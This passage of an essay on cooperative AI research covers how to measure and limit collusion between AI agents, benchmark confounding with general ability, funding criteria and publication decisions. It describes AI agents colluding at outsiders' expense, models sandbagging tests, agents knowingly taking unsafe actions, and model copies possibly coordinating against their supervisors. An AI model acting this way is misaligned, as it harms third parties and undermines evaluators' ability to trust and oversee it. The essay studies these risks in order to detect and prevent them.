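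It may also be impractical to ask everybody. If everyone must consent, a single household could hold up a useful agreement between two towns until it is paid. Voting avoids this, but a majority can then impose losses on a minority, and Arrow's theorem shows that no voting rule can have all the properties people would reasonably want. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that people could choose the goals of an institution and let an AI system design its rules. They also mention Polis, a platform that models its users' preferences partly from opinions they write in their own words. Such tools could help a negotiator find out what thousands of buyers want without a meeting, but the negotiator still could not consult people who do not exist yet or whom nobody recognises as affected.

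People who are included in an agreement can still be threatened into accepting it. A buyer who depends on a single supplier may consent to a bad contract because the alternative is worse, and a government may sign a treaty because foreign troops are at its border. Consent therefore works best alongside limits on coercion, and multilateral commitments and surrogate goals are more useful for that purpose.

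### How the directions compare

The ratings below are judgements of each direction's promise, since nobody has measured how much any of them shifts the balance between cooperation and collusion. A high neglect rating means companies would probably do little of the work without outside funding, so a funder could make more of a difference.

| Direction | Limits coercion | Limits collusion | Neglect by industry |
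|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral commitments | Medium: nobody signs a threat against himself, but members can jointly threaten others | Low: a cartel needs such a contract, so the benefit depends on an enforcer who can refuse it | Low: businesses want their agents to make reliable contracts |
| Safe Pareto improvements and surrogate goals | Medium: carried-out threats do less damage, but threats still work | Low: sellers could avoid price wars that benefit buyers | Medium: few people work on them, but advanced AIs may adopt them anyway |
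| Honest communication | Medium: receivers can ignore or check messages | Low between competitors, higher for reports to a supervisor | Low for trade between agents, high for reports to regulators |
| Training agents to refuse harm | Medium: models can learn not to make threats | Medium: models often miss harm that nobody points out to them | Medium: developers want to avoid blame, but sellers profit from obliging agents |
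| Anti-collusion research | Low: most of it concerns cartels | High: it targets harmful agreements, though detectors can help colluders practise | High: sellers lose by it, and marketplaces may too |
| Including affected people | Low: people can consent under threat | High if somebody can identify them and set a fair starting point | High: each outsider has too little at stake to pay for it |

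## Measuring the side effects and deciding what to fund and publish

Ratings like these are a matter of opinion until someone can measure what they describe. Clifton and Martin argued at their 2022 Cooperative AI Foundation seminar that researchers can't know whether they are making differential progress unless they can define it rigorously and measure it. AI safety researchers have since developed a way to tell progress in safety from progress in general ability, and it can serve as a model for a test of collusion.

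### Telling safety from general ability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines whether popular safety benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) measure anything other than general ability. If every more capable model also scores higher on a safety benchmark, a company can announce progress on safety when it has only trained a larger model. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing.

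They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores in a benchmark matrix $B$, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled each column to have mean 0 and variance 1. A test on which all models score between 80 and 90% then counts as much as one on which they range from 10 to 90%.

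Next, they reduced each row to a single number by principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. The list of weights is the first principal component. If $v_j$ is the weight of test $j$, the capabilities score of model $i$ is

$$G_i = \sum_{j=1}^{12} B_{ij}\, v_j.$$

If there were only two tests and their scores tended to rise together, both weights would be about 0.71. A model one standard deviation above average on both tests would score 1.41, while a model one standard deviation above average on one test and one below on the other would score 0. For the 26 chat models, the capabilities score accounted for 70.8% of the variation across all 12 tests.

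Finally, Ren and colleagues calculated the Spearman correlation between the capabilities score and each safety benchmark, reversing some scales so that a higher score always meant a safer model. This correlation depends only on the order of the models. It is 1 if the models are in the same order on both scores and −1 if the order is reversed. If five models are in the same order except that the top two are swapped, it is 0.9. They report the correlation as a percentage.

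| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that a model acting as judge rates highly | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Giving answers that users prefer | 62.1% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm to others in text adventures | −49.9% |
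| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

A developer could therefore expect a better result on ETHICS, TruthfulQA, MT-Bench or Chatbot Arena just from making a model more capable. On the other three benchmarks, more capable models tended to do worse. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures are out of date.

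Ren and colleagues compare these figures with the average correlation between two of their general tests, which was 67.5%. This comparison makes the safety benchmarks look a little more like general tests than they are, because a combined score is less noisy than a single test. A component that captures 70.8% of the variation in a set of tests has a correlation of about 84% with a typical test in that set. MT-Bench's correlation is close to that, but Chatbot Arena's is well below it.

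ETHICS tests what a model knows about morality, whereas MACHIAVELLI and Sycophancy test how it behaves. Ren and colleagues draw this distinction tentatively and warn against relying on it without measuring. If it holds for collusion, scores on a test of whether a model can recognise a cartel would mostly track general ability, while scores on a test of whether it joins one might not.

The choice of formula also matters. Ren and colleagues measured calibration in two ways on the same multiple-choice questions. Root mean squared calibration error had only a 20.1% correlation with accuracy, while the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation because it also improves when a model gets more answers right. A collusion benchmark could have the same fault. For example, the average price that agents charge rises if they keep a cartel agreement, but also if they overestimate what buyers will pay.

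### What later audits found

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 capability and safety benchmarks and compared the rankings. Some benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with tests of general ability than with each other, though the correlation with ability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. Safety rankings from benchmarks with the same label often differed, with correlations near or below zero. Two tests labelled "collusion" may therefore measure different things, which a researcher who uses only one of them would not discover.

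One example is BBQ, a test of social bias. It includes questions such as which of a man and a woman who often go to the gym together is strong, where the right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model may pick the man, but so may a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to scores on reasoning benchmarks than to scores on other bias benchmarks. Pricing games have a similar problem, because an agent that never sustains a high price may be unwilling to collude or may not be capable of it.

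Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. They found that two benchmarks gave more similar rankings if both used a language model as judge, and that this predicted similarity better than whether they tested the same concept. So if a researcher scored cooperation by counting completed tasks and collusion by having a model read the agents' messages, the difference between the two results might come from the scoring methods.

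A trade-off seen in a few models may disappear when more are tested. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), an audit of tests for AI agents, ran up to 22 models on four benchmarks. In the first seven models, recognising harmless behaviour in others seemed to trade off against not carrying out harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of randomly chosen groups of seven from these 18 would have shown a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Researchers who report a trade-off between cooperation and collusion from half a dozen models could easily make the same mistake.

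Wang and colleagues also found that a benchmark can reward the wrong behaviour. In R-Judge, a model labels records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. A program that labelled every record unsafe would score 0.690 on the benchmark's main measure, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results. Similarly, an agent that refused to work with anybody would get a perfect score on a test that measured only collusion. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes and counts a failed attempt as safe, so a similar test of collusion would count an agent as safe if it tried to collude and failed.

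### A paired test for collusion

Testing both good and bad cooperation avoids rewarding agents that refuse all cooperation. Suppose a team has trained a model to plan jointly with other agents and wants to know what else it has learned. The team scores the model before and after training on two sets of games. In one set, cooperation helps everyone, as when two towns treat their sewage. In the other, it harms outsiders, as when two sellers keep their prices high. Each score is the percentage of games in which the agents reach an agreement and keep it.

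The training may also have made the model more capable in general, which would raise both scores. To allow for this, the team calculates capabilities scores in the way that Ren and colleagues do and uses a range of other models to estimate how much each game score usually rises with general ability. Let $\Delta C$ and $\Delta K$ be the gains on the beneficial and harmful games, $\Delta G$ the gain in the capabilities score, and $\beta_C$ and $\beta_K$ the usual rise in each game score per unit of $G$. The remainders are

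$$R_C = \Delta C - \beta_C\,\Delta G \quad\text{and}\quad R_K = \Delta K - \beta_K\,\Delta G.$$

Suppose the capabilities score rises by 0.5, and a one-unit rise usually brings 8 more points on the beneficial games and 10 more on the harmful ones.

| | Games that help everyone | Games that harm outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 25 |
| After training | 62 | 33 |
| Gain | 12 | 8 |
| Gain that general ability predicts | 4 | 5 |
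| Remainder | 8 | 3 |

Judging by the remainders, practice in joint planning appears to improve good cooperation by 8 points and collusion by 3. Desai and colleagues propose a similar correction for future benchmark audits, removing the first principal component from every benchmark before comparing them.

But to decide whether the project does harm, the team should subtract only the gains that would have happened without it. Suppose one point of collusion does twice as much harm as a point of cooperation does good. The remainders, which describe what is specific to the method, give a net effect of 8 − (2 × 3) = +2, while the full gains give 12 − (2 × 8) = −4. If the training itself made the model more capable and nobody else would have done so, the team should use the full gains, because the five points of extra collusion that came with general ability are then also a side effect of the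 project.

A control group would make the result more convincing. The team could give another copy of the model the same amount of training on tasks it does alone. If this copy gains 4 points on the beneficial games and 5 on the harmful ones, the remainders are again 8 and 3, and the team does not need to rely on a comparison with other companies' models. Without a control group, the result depends heavily on the estimated slopes. If the true $\beta_K$ were 16 instead of 10, general ability would explain the whole gain in collusion.

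The team would also need many games. If each score comes from 400 independent games, the gain in collusion has a standard error of about 3.2 points from chance. The 95% interval for the remainder then runs from about −3 to 9, so the training may have had no specific effect on collusion. With 4,000 games per score, the interval is about 1 to 5. Neither interval accounts for the uncertainty about the slopes.

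Using the same payoffs in both sets of games, and changing only what happens to outsiders, makes the sets comparable and tests whether a model holds back when outsiders would suffer. But agreements with the same payoffs are equally hard to keep, so two agents that care only about their own payoffs should gain equally on both sets, whatever method the team used. Testing whether a method favours good cooperation in other ways requires harmful games that also include the features that make real collusion difficult, such as an authority to hide from or a court that will not enforce the agreement.

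### What the test would miss

The scores in the table do not distinguish the ability to collude from the inclination to do so. To separate the two, the team would have to run the games twice, once with instructions to cooperate with the other player and once without, much as Nakamura and colleagues did with their private channels. An agent may join an agreement even if it knows the agreement is harmful. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that in several of the 40 benchmarks it reviews, agents recognise unsafe actions and take them anyway. Some of the benchmarks also provide preliminary evidence that more capable models misbehave more on their own initiative or are easier to attack.

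A model may also behave differently in settings that the games do not cover. A team that tests pairs of sellers, for example, learns little about how a hundred agents sharing a message board would behave. The team could reserve some types of game for a final check, without using them to train the model or design the test, but it can't include situations that nobody has thought of.

Some models may deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. If the model hid its ability to collude both before and after the training, both collusion scores would be low and the gain would be close to zero. The team could guard against this by training a copy of each version to collude as well as it can. If the copy of the newer version learns faster or ends up better at colluding, the joint planning probably did help the model collude. This would create the kind of model the team is worried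 about, so the team would have to keep the copies secure.

Finally, the test result can inform a decision about publication but can't settle it, because the test only measures what a method does to one model. If the team publishes the method, other people may combine it with better models or use it for something else. A theoretical result, such as a theorem about contracts, doesn't change any model's score until somebody builds on it.

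### Whether existing benchmarks could detect collusion

Melting Pot is a collection of simulated worlds for testing how AI agents behave among unfamiliar partners. In a contest based on it, 23 teams submitted agents, and the organisers tested them in 51 scenarios the teams had not seen. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the results to estimate which social abilities each entry had. One of the researchers, José Hernández-Orallo, had been a discussant at Clifton and Martin's seminar.

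The organisers had marked each scenario for 16 possible demands, such as reciprocity or following a convention. Tešić and colleagues kept seven that went with lower scores and did not duplicate each other. For each entry, they estimated an ability $\theta_j$ to meet each demand $j$, along with a base chance $\rho$ of doing well where a demand is absent. The expected score in scenario $i$, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

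$$\Lambda_i = \prod_{j=1}^{7}\left[(1-\delta_{ij})\,\rho + \delta_{ij}\,\theta_j\right],$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if the scenario makes demand $j$ and 0 if it does not. Take an entry with a base chance of 0.95, a reciprocity of 0.6 and a forgiveness of 0.8. In a scenario that demands only reciprocity and forgiveness, its expected score is 0.95⁵ × 0.6 × 0.8 ≈ 0.37. Because the model multiplies the terms, being very forgiving cannot make up for a failure to reciprocate.

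The highest-scoring entries did especially well in scenarios with no social demands. Some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and at following conventions. The winner used rules its team had written by hand for particular worlds. A funder who judged these projects by total score could therefore have rewarded skill at avoiding the need to cooperate.

The profiles could not reveal a collusion externality, though. A Melting Pot score is the average return of only the agents under test, so an entry that prospers at the other agents' expense can score as well as one that makes every agent better off. The profiles also cannot separate teaching from sanctioning, one of the abilities a cartel needs, because the two demands occurred in exactly the same scenarios. The model predicted several entries' scores poorly, so Tešić and colleagues interpreted only the profiles that explained more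 than a quarter of the variation.

These faults look fixable. The organisers of a future contest could record what the other agents earn, mark the scenarios in which the tested agents can gain at the other agents' expense, and include enough scenarios to separate the demands. Researchers could then fit a profile before and after training to see which abilities had changed. A single collusion score would not show this.

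*CooperBench* covers more practical work, with 652 programming tasks from 12 open-source software libraries. In each task, two agents add different features to the same program. They can message each other but can't see each other's work. The features are compatible but often affect the same lines of code. The pair succeeds if their changes can be merged and the merged program passes the tests for both features.

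Pairs of agents based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, both since superseded, succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent that did both jobs. In a smaller experiment with 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Messages helped agents avoid editing the same lines but did not significantly improve their success rate. In one case, two agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed the values their code should use.

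The researchers also read 50 failed attempts to find out why they failed. In 42% of them, an agent had wrong expectations about its partner, often despite a clear message. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised, and in 26% the agents communicated badly. These causes match understanding, commitment and communication, three of the four elements of cooperative intelligence that Dafoe and colleagues describe. A project that improved any of the three could probably raise the CooperBench score.

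CooperBench controls for general ability by having the same model also do the tasks alone. Suppose training raises a model's score from 50% to 60% alone and from 25% to 40% in pairs. If pairs usually succeed half as often as single agents, general ability explains 5 of the 15 points that the pairs gained, and better teamwork explains the other 10. This would be good evidence of the training's benefits but not of its harms, because nobody outside the pair can lose anything in these tasks. If the training made models better at keeping promises, the benchmark would count that only as a benefit, even though the same skill could help hold a cartel together.

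A modest extension could fill the gap by adding a third agent that reviews the final program on behalf of a customer, and by making some features too difficult to complete in time. The pair could then either admit the failure or vouch for each other's unfinished work. Comparing how often agents vouched for unfinished work before and after the training would give a rough measure of collusion in the same kind of task used to measure the benefit.

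### What the Cooperative AI Foundation funds

The Cooperative AI Foundation's call for research proposals *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, which the foundation marks as high priority, covers this kind of work. The foundation is particularly likely to fund definitions and metrics that distinguish desirable from undesirable capabilities, or desirable from undesirable uses of the same capability. It also seeks research on how far differential progress is possible, and on whether particular capabilities would do more good than harm, either in general or in specific settings.

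The Cooperative AI Foundation expects to fund research on where cooperative capabilities come from only if the project aims at general conclusions about causes, such as how a feature of an agent's training affects what the agent can do. In its call for work on collusion, the foundation says it is unlikely to support a project that only demonstrates a correlation in one setting. Applicants have to explain why their results should hold for large systems of more advanced agents.

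A paired test with a control group would provide the causal evidence the criteria require, but a test in a single simulated market would not show that the result generalizes. Hardly anyone has run even a single-market test, so the foundation might do well to fund a small pilot on the condition that the team repeats it in other games if it finds an effect. The criteria also set no limit on acceptable collusion. A funder could ask applicants to name in advance the result that would make them change direction or withhold the method, because a team that decides after two years of work will find reasons to accept a 3-point increase in collusion.

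Researchers make most decisions about side effects long before anyone has measured them. In its course, the Cooperative AI Foundation describes the usual practice as actively considering risk when choosing a research direction or deciding whether to publish, and it recommends asking safety-minded colleagues for advice. The choice of direction deserves at least as much attention as the decision to publish, because a team can easily change a plan, whereas withholding a finished paper can end a doctoral student's career. When a team seeks advice, colleagues in cooperative AI may share its hopes for the field and miss the same dangers, so someone who has investigated cartels might be a better person to ask.

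### A questionnaire for researchers

Hendrycks and Mazeika offer a more formal way to consider such risks. Their X-Risk Sheet is a questionnaire that researchers complete for their own papers ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, meaning a risk that could permanently curtail humanity's potential). Eight of its 15 questions are about how the work could make advanced AI safer, six are about the balance between safety and general capabilities, and the last is for anything else. Researchers answer some questions in writing and others by ticking boxes, such as whether the work helps with planning or optimisation. No single answer is meant to be decisive.

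The most useful question for finding side effects is the one on "red teaming", which requires researchers to describe how their work could speed up general capabilities or bring catastrophic risks closer. Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventures that test whether agents behave morally. According to the answer, the team had modified a popular software library to make GPT-2, an early language model, run faster. This side effect is small, and similar tools already existed according to the sheet, but few readers would have noticed it in a paper about morality. For a paper on anomaly detection, the answer is that better detectors could help totalitarian governments stay in power.

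The sheet would need changes to be useful for assessing collusion risks, because its tick-box questions about side effects cover only general capabilities. A team that built a reputation system for artificial agents could honestly leave them all blank. The team might mention the system's value to a cartel only in answer to the red-teaming question, and only if they happened to think of cartels.

A version for cooperative AI could include more pointed questions:

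- If competing sellers used this method, who would lose, and would those people have to agree to it?
- Does the method work without a court, platform or other authority that could refuse to support a harmful agreement?
- Could a supervisor tell that agents were using it?
- Would it still be safe to publish if the agents had goals that nobody wanted them to have?

The reputation system would do badly on the first two questions if any group of agents could run it privately, and better if only a platform could run it and used it to record breaches of the platform's rules. The questions would therefore help a team improve a design as well as judge it.

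A questionnaire still depends on the honesty and imagination of whoever completes it. Hendrycks and Mazeika themselves co-wrote both Jiminy Cricket and the anomaly detection paper. They were candid about the drawbacks but concluded that both papers improved the balance between safety and capabilities. A funder could have an outsider write the red-teaming answer and let the team reply. It could also compare the answers with what happened a few years later, which would show how accurate such forecasts are.

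### Whether to release a benchmark

*CooperBench* was released openly and encourages others to train agents to score higher on it, in the hope that rare behaviour, such as dividing up the work or negotiating a plan, will become more reliable.

The case for releasing the benchmark is fairly strong. AI companies already have a commercial reason to train agents for joint programming, so the benchmark probably adds little to their ability to do so. For the same reason, it should get little credit for the benefits of better teamwork. Its main benefit is public knowledge of how well agents cooperate. Without an open benchmark, regulators and academics would have to rely on what companies choose to tell them.

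The balance is different for a test of an ability that companies have less reason to develop. Suppose a team writes several hundred questions to test whether a model understands that its copies will probably make the same choice it does. A regulator could use them to identify pricing agents that might keep their prices high without exchanging messages. But a developer could also train a model on them, and the model's copies might then cooperate better with each other, perhaps against the people supervising them.

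Asking people not to train on the questions would offer little protection. Ren and colleagues conclude that later researchers easily ignore norms for using benchmarks, and they cite BBQ as an example. Its creators included some questions with clear answers as a comparison for the ambiguous ones. Scores on the clear questions mostly reflect general ability, yet developers such as Google DeepMind have reported them as evidence of safety.

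The team could instead publish its findings with a few sample questions and give the full set only to regulators and trusted evaluators. The test would then stay useful for longer, since models could not have learned the answers during training. But fewer people could check the questions for mistakes. Secrecy is pointless if a developer could write equally good questions in a week. It makes most sense for material that takes a lot of work to produce, such as thousands of questions with answers that experts have checked.

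If the team is unsure, it can wait. Suppose it believes that publishing everything has an 80% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 20% chance of doing 30 units of harm. The expected value of publishing now is (0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 30) = +2. Suppose also that a year of private experiments would show which outcome to expect, but the delay would reduce the good from 10 units to 8. The team would then publish only if the experiments showed that publishing would do good, so the expected value of waiting is 0.8 × 8 = 6.4. Waiting is better unless the delay reduces the good by more than 7.5 units. This calculation assumes that the team can use the experiments to distinguish harmless questions from harmful ones, and that nobody else publishes a similar set in the meantime.
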